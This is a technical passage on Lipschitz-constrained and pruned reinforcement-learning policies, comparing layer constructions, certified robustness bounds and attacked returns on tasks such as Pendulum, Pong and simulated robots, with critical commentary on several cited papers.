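We can fix a bound on a policy's Lipschitz constant before training by building the network from layers whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 for any parameter values. Penalties also lower the bound, but its final value is known only after training. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so the whole network is also 1-Lipschitz, and multiplying its output by γ changes the bound to γ. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then train the parameters without a penalty, and the bound holds for every observation, including those not seen in training.

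In the earlier sections, a loose bound only weakened the certificate, but here it also restricts the policy. If a type of layer produces networks whose true Lipschitz constant is a tenth of their bound, a policy built from such layers with a bound of 10 can have a true constant of at most 1.

### Four kinds of layer

**Spectral normalization** divides a matrix of free parameters A by its spectral norm:

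W = A/‖A‖₂

The largest singular value of W is then 1, but the others can be much smaller. For the large random matrices described earlier, the spectral norm is about twice the typical stretch, so each normalized layer halves the length of a typical vector. Five layers shrink it by a factor of 32, and the activations shrink it further. The bound of 1 still allows for a vector that lies along the most-stretched direction of every layer, so spectral normalization gives the loosest bound of the four constructions.

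**Almost-orthogonal (AOL) layers** rescale each column of A separately:

W = AD, where D is diagonal and D_ii = (Σⱼ |AᵀA|_ij)^(−1/2)

The norm of W is at most 1 because the diagonal matrix of row sums of |AᵀA| is at least as large as AᵀA in every direction. If the columns of A are orthogonal, the columns of W are orthogonal and have length 1. Barbara and colleagues print the square root in the formula for W where the inverse square root belongs.

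**Cayley layers** make W exactly orthogonal. From a free square matrix P, they form S = P − Pᵀ and then

W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹

Every singular value of W is 1, so the layer preserves the length of every vector. In two dimensions, W is a rotation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that the product bound becomes meaningful when every linear layer preserves the length of the gradient.

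For example, for the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), spectral normalization gives singular values of 1 and 0.38, and AOL gives 1 and 0.41. In a Cayley layer, both singular values are always 1. AOL improves little on spectral normalization for this matrix, but in practice training tends to bring AOL's weights close to orthogonal.

None of the three constructions accounts for the activation function, and the absolute-value network shows how this limits what a network can compute. If each matrix has a norm of at most 1, the best available weights are (1, −1)ᵀ/√2 and (1, 1)/√2, and the block computes |x|/2. A chain of ten blocks computes |x|/1,024. Orthogonality doesn't help, because both matrices already preserve length as far as their shapes allow.

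**Sandwich layers** solve this problem by treating the weights and the activation σ together. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, define the layer as

g(x) = √2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b)

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and a version of the Cayley transform produces A and B so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. To see that the layer is 1-Lipschitz, let Δ be a change in x and p the resulting change in Ψσ(…). The slopes of σ lie between 0 and 1, which gives ‖p‖² ≤ √2·p·BΔ. The output changes by √2Aᵀp, and

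‖√2Aᵀp‖² = 2‖p‖² − 2‖Bᵀp‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − ‖Δ − √2Bᵀp‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖²

Wang and Manchester derived the Sandwich layer from LipSDP. They proved that Sandwich layers can represent every network for which LipSDP proves the chosen bound, and no others. LipSDP proves a bound of 1 for the absolute-value network, so a Sandwich network with a bound of 1 can compute |x| exactly. After training, the layers convert into an ordinary feedforward network, so they add no computation when the agent acts.

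### A test with sudden jumps

Wang and Manchester fitted networks to a square wave that jumps between 0 and 1. No Lipschitz function can match the jumps, so training pushes each network to be as steep as its construction allows. The table gives the resulting tightness ratios.

| Layer | Bound 1 | Bound 5 | Bound 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Orthogonal | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
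| Sandwich | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

With a bound of 1, each layer in all three networks was at least 99% tight. The AOL and orthogonal networks lost steepness only when the layers were combined. The Sandwich network had a proven bound of 1 even though the spectral norms of its weight matrices multiplied to 65.9, so limiting that product to 1 would have ruled this network out.

### Pendulum swing-up

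Until 2024, spectral normalization was the only one of these constructions tested in deep reinforcement learning, as far as Barbara and colleagues knew. They compared all four, starting with a pendulum that the agent has to swing upright and balance. The agent loses reward for the pendulum's angle and speed and for the torque applied, which is limited to between −1 and 1 newton metre. The best policy switches abruptly between these two limits.

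They trained ordinary and Sandwich policies of similar size with PPO, ten for each setting. A Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 earned a reward of −157, compared with −153 for an unconstrained one. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.11 at each step stopped the unconstrained policy from holding the pendulum up, while the Sandwich policy held it up with minor oscillations. The attack was fairly strong because it used gradients through the simulator to lower the reward over 50 steps at a time. A 0.1-second delay in the observations produced the same results.

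The certificate guarantees that this attack changes the torque by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44 newton metres, less than a quarter of the full range. The pendulum stayed up in experiments, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

Across the other settings, a smaller bound generally gave a more robust policy, until the bound fell to 3. Policies with that bound performed worse even without an attack.

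### Pong

For Pong, Barbara and colleagues trained four policies for each kind of layer and each bound. They then searched for the smallest attack that made a policy lose, using PGD to change its output as much as possible. They used gradient ascent to find the largest sensitivity.

| Policy | Bound | Largest sensitivity found | Tightness ratio | Score | ℓ2 attack needed | ℓ∞ attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
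| Unconstrained | – | 738 | – | 20.1 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalization | 10 | 2.78 | 0.28 | −19.4 | – | – |
| AOL | 10 | 2.95 | 0.30 | −16.9 | – | – |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 0.90 | 17.8 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 0.69 | 19.5 | over 200 | 2.08 |
| Spectral normalization | 100 | 42.4 | 0.42 | 14.8 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 0.17 | 8.9 | 42.3 | 1.20 |
| Cayley | 100 | 47.0 | 0.47 | 20.4 | 54.0 | 0.76 |
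| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 0.43 | 20.2 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The paper gives no units for attack sizes, but the random noise sizes it reports make sense only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. If so, an attack of less than half a brightness level per pixel was enough to defeat the unconstrained policy, while the Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 10 withstood attacks of up to about two levels.

At bounds of 20 or below, no policy with spectral normalization or AOL learned to win at Pong. With a bound of 20, the spectrally normalized policies reached a sensitivity of at least 6.05 but scored −18.7. Sandwich policies with a bound of 5 scored 17.5, even though their sensitivity can't exceed 5. Low sensitivity therefore doesn't explain the losses, and the difference must come from which functions the layers can represent or how easily PPO can train them. Spectral normalization and AOL also learned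 very slowly at larger bounds, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

A high tightness ratio doesn't guarantee a good policy. At a bound of 10, Cayley layers were tighter than Sandwich layers, but the Sandwich policies scored higher and withstood larger attacks. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent. A low ratio can also result from the task rather than the layer. The Cayley ratio fell from 0.91 at a bound of 5 to 0.47 at 100, perhaps because a good Pong policy doesn't need the extra sensitivity.

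These experiments used small networks and two tasks. Similar constructions now work at a much larger scale in image classification. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz classifiers with one to two billion parameters, using orthogonal matrices and an activation based on the absolute value. Researchers in reinforcement learning have been slower to adopt these constructions. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) still lists reinforcement learning as future work.

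### SortRL

The four constructions above bound the network in the ℓ2 norm, while most observation attacks have an ℓ∞ budget. SortRL, the method of Nie and colleagues, uses a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Each neuron adds its own vector of biases b to its input x, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and computes a weighted sum:

output = Σ (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1) · (i-th largest entry of |x + b|), with ρ between 0 and 1

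Suppose x = (0.5, 0.2), b = (0.4, −0.5) and ρ = 0.5. The entries of |x + b| are 0.9 and 0.3, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the neuron outputs 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.525. The weights are fixed, so training adjusts only the biases. If ρ = 0, the neuron outputs the largest entry of |x + b|, which is the ℓ∞ distance from x to −b.

If no entry of x changes by more than ε, neither does any entry of |x + b|. The i-th largest entry also changes by at most ε, even if the order changes. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the output changes by at most ε. Stacking such layers preserves this property, so half the margin is a certified radius.

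These networks are hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning. A neuron's output is never negative, so the outputs drift upwards from layer to layer unless each layer subtracts its average output. That average keeps shifting while the agent learns, because changes in the agent's behaviour change the observations it sees. Nie and colleagues therefore train an ordinary DQN or PPO agent first, record its actions (in 100,000 states for the video games), and then train the SortRL network to copy them.

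The training loss rewards agreement with the teacher and increases the margin wherever the network already agrees with the teacher but its margin is below a chosen threshold. Training first emphasizes copying the teacher and gradually shifts towards robustness. Because sorting is slow, training estimates the weighted sum by keeping each entry with probability 1 − ρ and taking the largest one left, which gives the right value on average.

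The table shows returns under a ten-step PGD attack in which each pixel can change by up to 5 brightness levels out of 255.

| Game | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, attacked | RADIAL-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 33.9 | 29.1 |
| RoadRunner | 43,697 | 40,905 | 23,820 |
| BankHeist | 1,324 | 1,318 | 1,183 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Nie and colleagues also tested larger budgets with stronger attacks, including 30-step PGD and several attacks with random starting points. On Freeway with a budget of 20/255, SortRL earned a reward of 27.2. The best earlier method, BCL-RADIAL, which trains the agent against gradually stronger attacks, earned 21.2.

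Certifying an action at 20/255 requires a margin of 0.157, and the network can't scale up its scores to reach it. SortRL also needs a good teacher and handles only discrete actions. It lost a little clean return on MountainCar and LunarLander, two simple control tasks, but did about as well as its teachers in the video games.

### Copying an expert with continuous actions

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions without using rewards. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, add a Lipschitz bound that also works for continuous actions. They give each layer a trainable limit on its ℓ∞ norm and rescale the weights to match it. The product of these limits bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. A penalty lowers this product whenever it is above a target.

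The penalty doesn't strictly enforce the target, so the final product can exceed it. But the product is known exactly after training and gives a valid bound for all observations.

The table compares ordinary cloning with the bounded version. The ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget is 0.10 for CartPole and 0.03 for the others. The attacked return is the lowest of the returns under random noise, Robust Sarsa and a learned adversary.

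| Task | Target | Clean return, ordinary | Clean return, bounded | Attacked return, ordinary | Attacked return, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2d | 30 | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

The policies became more robust and lost little clean return, but some of the certificates are weak. For Hopper, a Lipschitz bound of 50 and a perturbation budget of 0.03 allow each torque to change by up to 1.5, out of a full range of 2. For Humanoid, the limit on this change is 0.15.

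Wu and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss of value for policies without randomness, where the total variation distance is of no use. With rewards between 0 and R_max and a policy with Lipschitz constant L,

loss of value ≤ [L_r + γR_max·L_P/(1 − γ)] · Lε/(1 − γ)

Here L_r bounds how fast the reward changes with the action, and L_P bounds how fast the next-state distribution changes with the action, measured by total variation distance. No finite L_P exists for Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, because their simulator is deterministic. Two slightly different torques generally lead to two different next states, and the total variation distance between those outcomes is 1 however close the states are. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these robots.

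### Smoothing humanoid robots

Engineers who build walking robots also limit how sensitive their policies are, mainly to prevent vibration. Simulators often assume that motors respond instantly, so policies learn to rely on rapid torque changes that real motors can't follow.

A common remedy is to penalize the gradient of log π(a | s) with respect to the observation, at states sampled during training. This makes the policy smoother around those states but gives no guarantee for the rest of the observation space.

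Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalization. They tested it on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. The robot moved about as steadily as with the penalty, and training needed much less GPU memory, which matters when thousands of simulations run in parallel.

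This construction can certify the mean action, but only if the norms are exact. Shin and colleagues estimate each norm by power iteration, so the normalized matrices can have norms slightly above 1.

Their limit on the gradient of log π is weaker because the gradient grows with the distance between the sampled action and the mean, so no limit holds for all actions. They assume a distance of at most two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of samples for a single torque. TOCABI's policy controls 12 torques, and their combined distance usually exceeds two standard deviations. The total variation distance does not depend on which action the agent samples. With their noise of σ = 0.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, it is at most about 2ε.

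*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) returns to a penalty on sampled gradients but allows different sensitivities in different directions. Its policy for the Unitree G1 robot outputs target positions for the joints, and a fixed controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring. When something pushes a joint, the joint feels as stiff as the spring if the target stays still, but only a fifth as stiff if the target moves 80% as far in the same direction.

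A soft joint therefore requires a sensitive policy. Limiting the policy's Lipschitz constant pushes the joint's stiffness towards that of the spring, which may be too stiff for a robot that has to absorb impacts. He and Nakamura instead penalize the resulting stiffness when it exceeds a limit derived from the task. When they dropped a 2.5-kilogram weight attached to the real robot's hand, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds with the penalty and 2.4 seconds without it.

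In a simulated stepping test, the stiffness stayed within its limit in all sampled directions, but this result is not a certificate. The penalty covers only the policy's response to the latest joint positions, so an attacker could still exploit other inputs, such as joint velocities.

### When a task needs a sharp switch

The main objection to a small Lipschitz constant is that some tasks require very different actions for similar observations. A policy with constant L can change its output by Δ only between observations at least Δ/L apart. With a bound of 4, the pendulum policy can switch between torques of −1 and 1 only if the observations are at least 0.5 apart, and this barely reduced its reward. With a bound of 3, the distance is 0.67 and performance is worse. He and Nakamura also found a threshold for their robot, where a uniform limit below about 2 made control unstable. The values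 3 and 2 aren't comparable, because a Lipschitz constant depends on the units of the observations and actions.

The sensitivity of trained policies varies widely between tasks. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) measured it for cloned robot policies by slightly disturbing the robot and comparing the policy's outputs. The average was 0.90 for pushing a T-shaped block and 14.07 for a kitchen task in which the robot can do several jobs in different orders. They found that when experts act differently in similar situations, the policy learns to switch rapidly between those behaviours as the observation changes. A low global Lipschitz bound would prevent this rapid switching. However, the measurements cover only these trained policies, and a smoother policy might do equally well.

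The objection only partly applies to discrete actions. A policy that always takes the top-scoring action can switch actions anywhere, however small L is, because dividing all the scores by 100 reduces L without changing which action scores highest. A small L then reduces the margins but needn't reduce the return. A PPO policy, however, usually samples its actions from a softmax, so small score differences make it act almost at random. This may partly explain why the tightly bounded spectral-normalization policies failed at Pong.

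Some loss of return is unavoidable under attack. If two states less than 2ε apart require different actions, an attacker can show the agent the midpoint in both cases, and no policy without memory can act correctly in both. But a global bound can reduce return further. The pendulum attack of 0.11 can confuse only states less than 0.22 apart, and a policy with L = 9.1 could switch fully over that distance. A bound of 4 limits the torque change under attack to 0.44 instead of 1, but more than doubles the distance needed for a full switch. The bound also applies everywhere, including regions where a sharp switch would be harmless because the agent's observations never come close to it.

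## Pruning and the layer-wise bound

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to save memory and computing time. It may also tighten a certificate, because layer-wise bounds depend on the size of the weights. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, by Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, uses this idea to prove a theorem about observation attacks. According to the abstract, pruning never makes a policy less robust, but the proof shows only that pruning never raises a particular upper bound on the loss of value.

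### A norm that pruning cannot raise

The usual product of spectral norms can rise when we remove a weight. For example, we can set the −1 in the first matrix to zero, which gives the second:

```
[ 1   1 ]        [ 1   1 ]
[ 1  −1 ]        [ 1   0 ]
```

The first matrix stretches every vector by a factor of √2, or about 1.414, while the second has a spectral norm of about 1.618. The norm is larger because the −1 had been cancelling part of the effect of another weight. For example, the first matrix maps (1, 1) to (2, 0), while the second maps it to the longer vector (2, 1).

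Pedley and colleagues therefore replace each spectral norm with a larger quantity:

min{ ‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁‖W‖∞) }

The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖∞ are the largest absolute column and row sums. Multiplying these minimums over all layers gives the surrogate L̃, assuming 1-Lipschitz activations such as ReLU or tanh.

L̃ is a valid bound because neither quantity can be smaller than the spectral norm. ‖W‖_F² is the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least the largest of them, which is the squared spectral norm. The squared spectral norm is also the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, so it is at most that matrix's largest absolute row sum. That sum is at most ‖W‖₁‖W‖∞.

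Setting an entry to zero removes a nonnegative term from the Frobenius sum, one row sum and one column sum. None of these sums can increase, so the largest row and column sums, the minimum of the two quantities, and the product over layers can't increase either. In the example, the surrogate falls from 2 to 1.732 while the spectral norm rises.

A pruning step does not always lower the surrogate, although the paper says that every step strictly lowers it. For example, setting one of the 1s in a 2 × 2 identity matrix to zero leaves the surrogate at 1.

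The disadvantage is a much looser bound. An orthogonal 256 × 256 matrix has a spectral norm of 1 but a Frobenius norm of 16, and if the matrix is random, the other quantity is about 14. For ℓ∞ budgets, the absolute-matrix bound described earlier would be a better choice. It never exceeds the product bound in that norm, and pruning can't raise it either, because every entry of |W_K|…|W₁| is a sum of nonnegative products.

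### Pruning can make a policy more sensitive

A lower bound on sensitivity would rule out a less sensitive network, but L̃ is an upper bound, so the true sensitivity can rise while L̃ falls. The network

relu(x) − relu(x)

always outputs 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Its weight matrices are (1, 1)ᵀ and (1, −1), which give L̃ = √2 × √2 = 2. If we prune the second output weight, the network becomes relu(x). Its Lipschitz constant rises to 1, while L̃ falls to √2 × 1 = 1.414.

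This can also increase the damage from an attack. Suppose the true state is always x = 0, the cost is the square of the action, and the policy adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. Without an attack, both networks output a mean of 0, so their expected cost is 0.01. An attacker who shows the agent x = 0.1 doesn't affect the original policy but doubles the pruned policy's expected cost to 0.02.

A certificate for a pruned network doesn't automatically cover the original network, or vice versa. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) transfers a certificate between them by bounding how much their outputs differ. If no score differs by more than τ anywhere in the ball, the two networks' margins differ by at most 2τ. For example, if the pruned network has a proven margin of 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the original has a margin of at least 0.3.

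### The size of the bound

The main theorem combines L̃ with the value-loss theorem of Zhang and colleagues:

loss of value ≤ α·c·L̃·ε

The experiments use γ = 0.99 and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, so α is 19,802·R_max and c is 0.399/0.1 = 3.99. No policy can lose more than 200·R_max, so the bound is informative only if

L̃ε < 200/(19,802 × 3.99) ≈ 0.0025

The mean action must therefore shift by no more than about 0.0025 under any attack. That is about 0.125% of the range of Hopper's torques and a fortieth of the noise the policy already adds.

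The proof uses the ℓ2 norm for ε, but the paper also states the theorem for ℓ∞ budgets and uses them in its experiments. Hopper's ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of about 0.25, so L̃ must be below about 0.01. The policy network has two hidden layers of 256 units. With unscaled orthogonal initialization, its three weight matrices give an initial L̃ of about √11 × 14 × √3 ≈ 80. Even the product of their spectral norms, which is 1, would be about 100 times too large.

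A second theorem averages the total variation distance over the states the agent visits. But it then bounds that average with L̃, so the certificate computed from the weights is no better.

### Three parts of the regret

Regret is the amount by which a policy's return falls short of that of some comparison policy. Pedley and colleagues split the regret of a pruned policy under attack into three parts:

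1. the regret of the original policy without an attack
2. the return lost by pruning, also without an attack
3. the return that the pruned policy loses under attack

These parts add up exactly to the total. The theorem keeps the first part and replaces the second with α·c·S·‖Δθ‖ and the third with α·c·L̃·ε, where L̃ now refers to the pruned network. ‖Δθ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the removed weights. S measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its weights, averaged over visited states and over the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

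Pruning more weights raises ‖Δθ‖ and can lower L̃, so the paper describes the best sparsity as a balance between the two. Removing every weight reduces L̃ to 0, but the policy then ignores its observations.

This balance depends on which weights are pruned. If the weights are roughly Gaussian, removing the half with the smallest magnitudes lowers a matrix's Frobenius norm by only 4% and its typical row sum by 20%. Removing a random half lowers them by 29% and 50%, but makes ‖Δθ‖ more than 2.6 times as large. Magnitude pruning therefore keeps the second term small, while random pruning reduces the third more.

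The decomposition can't predict the best sparsity, however, because both bounds are far too loose. For a linear policy with observations of length 1, removing a single weight of 0.01 makes the second term about 790·R_max, almost four times the largest possible loss. The bound is also never negative, although pruning sometimes improves the return. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) reports that gradual magnitude pruning greatly improved the performance of value-based agents.

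Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, bounds the change in the action directly. If pruning changes only layer k, by a matrix δW_k, the action in state s changes by at most

‖δW_k‖₂ · C_k(s)

Without biases, C_k(s) is the length of s times the product of the spectral norms of all the other layers. Biases add further terms. The earlier layers limit the size of the signal that reaches the changed weights, and the later layers limit how much the resulting error grows. The bound doesn't require averaging over a path of weights, but it applies to a single action, not to the return.

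For several pruned layers, Shamrai adds up these bounds using only the norms from before pruning. The result can be too small, because pruning can raise a spectral norm. Suppose two ReLU layers each have a 64 × 64 Hadamard matrix, which has perpendicular rows and entries of 1 or −1. Each matrix has 1s throughout its first row and column and a spectral norm of 8. If we replace every −1 with 0, the formula limits the output change to 512 for an input of length 1, but the output changes by about 1,016 when every input coordinate is 1/8. The formula becomes valid if it uses the larger of each layer's norms before and after pruning.

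### A bound from the local Jacobian

Pedley and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the network's Jacobian J(s) at the current state. For a perturbation of length δ,

TV ≤ c·(‖J(s)‖₂·δ + ½βδ²)

Here β limits how fast the Jacobian changes with the observation. The first term is the change we would get if the network were linear, and the second accounts for its curvature.

This bound requires a smooth network. The Jacobian of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches, so in general no finite β exists, yet the paper describes the bound as exact for ReLU networks. At x = −0.01, relu(x) has slope 0, so the linear term alone would allow no change, but a perturbation of 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.09.

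A network with tanh units has a finite β, but a certificate needs a proven value for it. The local bound can also be larger than the global one, contrary to the paper's claim. For example, tanh(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and β ≈ 0.77. For a perturbation of 0.25 from x = 0, the global bound on the output change is 0.25, while the local bound is 0.274. When both bounds are available, we can use the smaller.

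Pruning can raise the local bound, as the paper acknowledges. For example, pruning one output weight in tanh(x) − tanh(x) raises the slope at 0 from 0 to 1. The local bound must also meet the same threshold for the return. For Hopper, this requires a Jacobian norm below about 0.01 in typical states, even before adding the curvature term.

### Experiments on three simulated robots

Pedley and colleagues trained PPO agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah for 50 million steps, with five random seeds. Pruning began after the first quarter of training and gradually removed weights from the policy and value networks. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah.

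The comparison covers four ways of choosing which weights to remove. Random pruning selects weights regardless of their values, magnitude pruning removes those with the smallest absolute values, and saliency pruning removes those with the smallest estimated effect on the training loss. The fourth method combines magnitude pruning with a straight-through estimator, which lets gradients pass through the pruning mask.

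The four attacks were random noise, MAD, Robust Sarsa and a value-guided attack. The value-guided attack searches for the observation with the lowest value under the value network. That observation needn't lead to a bad action, so this attack can be weak.

The table gives each method's "sweet spot", the sparsity with the highest average of clean and attacked performance. All returns are scaled so that an unpruned agent trained with the SA penalty scores 1. The paper doesn't define its "worst" column, which presumably refers to the most damaging attack.

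| Task | Pruning method | Weights removed | Clean return | Attacked return, average | Attacked return, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Magnitude | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.63 |
| Hopper | Straight-through magnitude | 90% | 0.95 | 1.22 | 1.53 |
| Hopper | Random | 90% | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.51 |
| Hopper | Saliency | 85% | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.66 |
| Walker2d | Magnitude | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.09 |
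| Walker2d | Straight-through magnitude | 70% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Walker2d | Random | 30% | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Walker2d | Saliency | 30% | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| HalfCheetah | Magnitude | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah | Straight-through magnitude | 50% | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.47 |
| HalfCheetah | Random | 85% | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| HalfCheetah | Saliency | 85% | 0.99 | 1.26 | 1.37 |

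Most pruned agents did better under attack than the unpruned one. On Walker2d, however, straight-through magnitude pruning lowered the worst attacked return to 0.81 and saliency pruning to 0.94.

According to the paper's text, the best sparsity is about 30–50% for Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% for HalfCheetah, but half of the sweet spots in the table are at 85% or 90%. The text also describes magnitude pruning as the most consistent method and random pruning as the least reliable, yet random pruning has the highest average attacked return on every task. That is consistent with its larger effect on the norms, but with five seeds it could also be chance.

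Choosing the best sparsity after seeing the results makes pruning look better than it is. The paper's tables list seven sparsities. If pruning had no effect and each score had independent random error of 10%, the best of the seven would still average about 14% above the true value.

A separate table gives the worst seed's return at the sweet spot, averaged over the attacks. The paper cites this table as evidence that the gains don't depend on lucky seeds, but seven of the twelve scores are below the baseline of 1, including 0.53 for magnitude pruning on Walker2d and 0.22 for its straight-through version. Part of the shortfall may arise because the worst seed is being compared with an average, as the paper doesn't say whether the baseline is also a worst seed.

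An attack can do more damage even when the return under attack rises. With magnitude pruning on Walker2d, the clean return rose by 33% and the worst attacked return by only 9%. If the unpruned agent earned 4,000 without an attack and 2,000 with one, the pruned agent would earn 5,320 and 2,180. The loss from the attack, which is what the theorem bounds, would grow from 2,000 to 3,140. Pruning may simply have produced a better agent, as it did for Obando Ceron and colleagues.

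The gains on Hopper were largest against MAD and Robust Sarsa, where pruning 40–60% of the weights raised reward by several hundred points. They were smaller and less consistent against the value-guided attack. Pedley and colleagues suggest that pruning protects against generic perturbations better than against targeted ones, but Robust Sarsa is also a targeted attack, since it searches for actions with low estimated value.

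Pruning helped on Hopper both with and without the SA penalty, and adding the penalty to pruning made only a modest difference. Updating the pruning mask every 10 to 20 steps gave more stable results than updating it at every step. Frequent mask changes can interact with gradient noise, so the smallest steps may not work best, even though one would expect them to from the paper's argument for gradual pruning.

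These experiments don't test the theorem, which compares a network before and after pruning with all other weights fixed. Here the agents continued to learn between pruning steps, and their remaining weights could grow. A direct test would be to prune a finished policy without retraining and measure L̃ and the attacked return at each sparsity. The introduction reports up to 25% higher "certified robustness", but the paper's tables list only returns, not L̃ or the certified bound.

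### Evidence from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had already linked sparsity to Lipschitz bounds. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, proved that an upper bound on the expected local Lipschitz constant falls as random pruning removes more weights. Like L̃, their ℓ2 bound uses a product of Frobenius norms. In their experiments, moderately sparse networks were more robust than dense ones, but very sparse networks could be less robust.

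A classifier's certified radius depends on its margin as well as its Lipschitz constant. If heavy pruning shrinks the margin faster than it shrinks the constant, the radius falls. The same applies to an agent with discrete actions.

In *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the loss of robustness to the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest to its smallest singular value. When they raised the sparsity of one classifier from 90% to 95%, its accuracy under a strong set of attacks fell from 49.9% to 45.6%. With an added penalty on the weights, it fell only from 54.1% to 53.5%. But the penalty acts on the Frobenius norm, so the result doesn't show that the condition number is the cause. A high condition number can also be harmless. A layer whose weights on one input are all zero has an infinite condition number, but perturbing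 that input can't change the layer's output.

Pruning can also make a network easier to verify. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, used branch and bound to certify pruned classifiers and found that pruning raised certified accuracy by up to 24.5% for networks trained against attacks. They explain the gain by noting that smaller weights give narrower intervals in interval bound propagation and that pruning can leave fewer undecided ReLUs.

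Neither improvement is guaranteed. Consider the unit relu(x + y), with x between −1 and 1 and y between −11 and −9. Its input is always negative, so it always outputs 0. If we prune the weight on y, the unit becomes relu(x), whose input can be negative or positive, so it can output anything from 0 to 1. Pruning has narrowed the interval entering the ReLU but widened the interval leaving it.

In *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how certificates change with sparsity. They pruned small image classifiers by magnitude, retrained them to the same accuracy and gave α,β-CROWN five minutes to certify each of 100 images. The table shows the average number certified over ten networks. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.006 for handwritten digits and 0.0003 for images of frost on Mars.

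| Weights removed | Digits certified | Mars images certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.6 | 77.3 |
| 20% | 75.0 | 77.6 |
| 50% | 84.5 | 78.5 |
| 70% | 65.9 | 82.1 |
| 80% | 51.2 | 81.4 |

The small gain for digits at 50% could be chance, since the standard deviation across the unpruned networks was 22 images. The fall at 80% is much larger than chance would explain. On the Mars images, heavy pruning helped at small budgets, but at the two largest budgets no pruned group had a higher average than the unpruned networks.

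## How far certificates lie from what attacks achieve

A policy's worst-case return is at most its return under any attack and at least its certified return. For some agents the gap is large. Zhang and colleagues trained one SA-DQN agent for Pong with gradient search instead of relaxation. At a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel, the agent won every point under PGD, but their bounds certified none of its actions. Nie and colleagues list a WocaR agent that also won every point, with 59% of its actions certified.

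A certificate for one perturbation budget guarantees nothing at a larger one. An SA-DQN agent trained with convex relaxation had 100% of its Pong actions certified at 1/255, but it scored −19.75, close to the minimum of −21, when Oikarinen and colleagues attacked it at 5/255.

### Certification rates and attacked returns

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), the paper that introduced CAR-DQN, lists certification rates and returns under attack for the same agents at three budgets. All the agents trained with a budget of 1/255. The table shows the lower of the returns under two attacks, ten-step PGD and MinBest, which also uses gradients to make the agent's preferred action less likely.

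| Game | Agent | Certified at 1/255 | Return at 1/255 | Return at 3/255 | Return at 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN, gradient search | 0% | 21 | −19.4 | −21 |
| Pong | CAR-DQN, gradient search | 0% | 21 | 16.8 | −21 |
| Pong | SA-DQN, relaxation | 100% | 21 | 21 | −19.6 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 90% | 21 | 21 | 4.9 |
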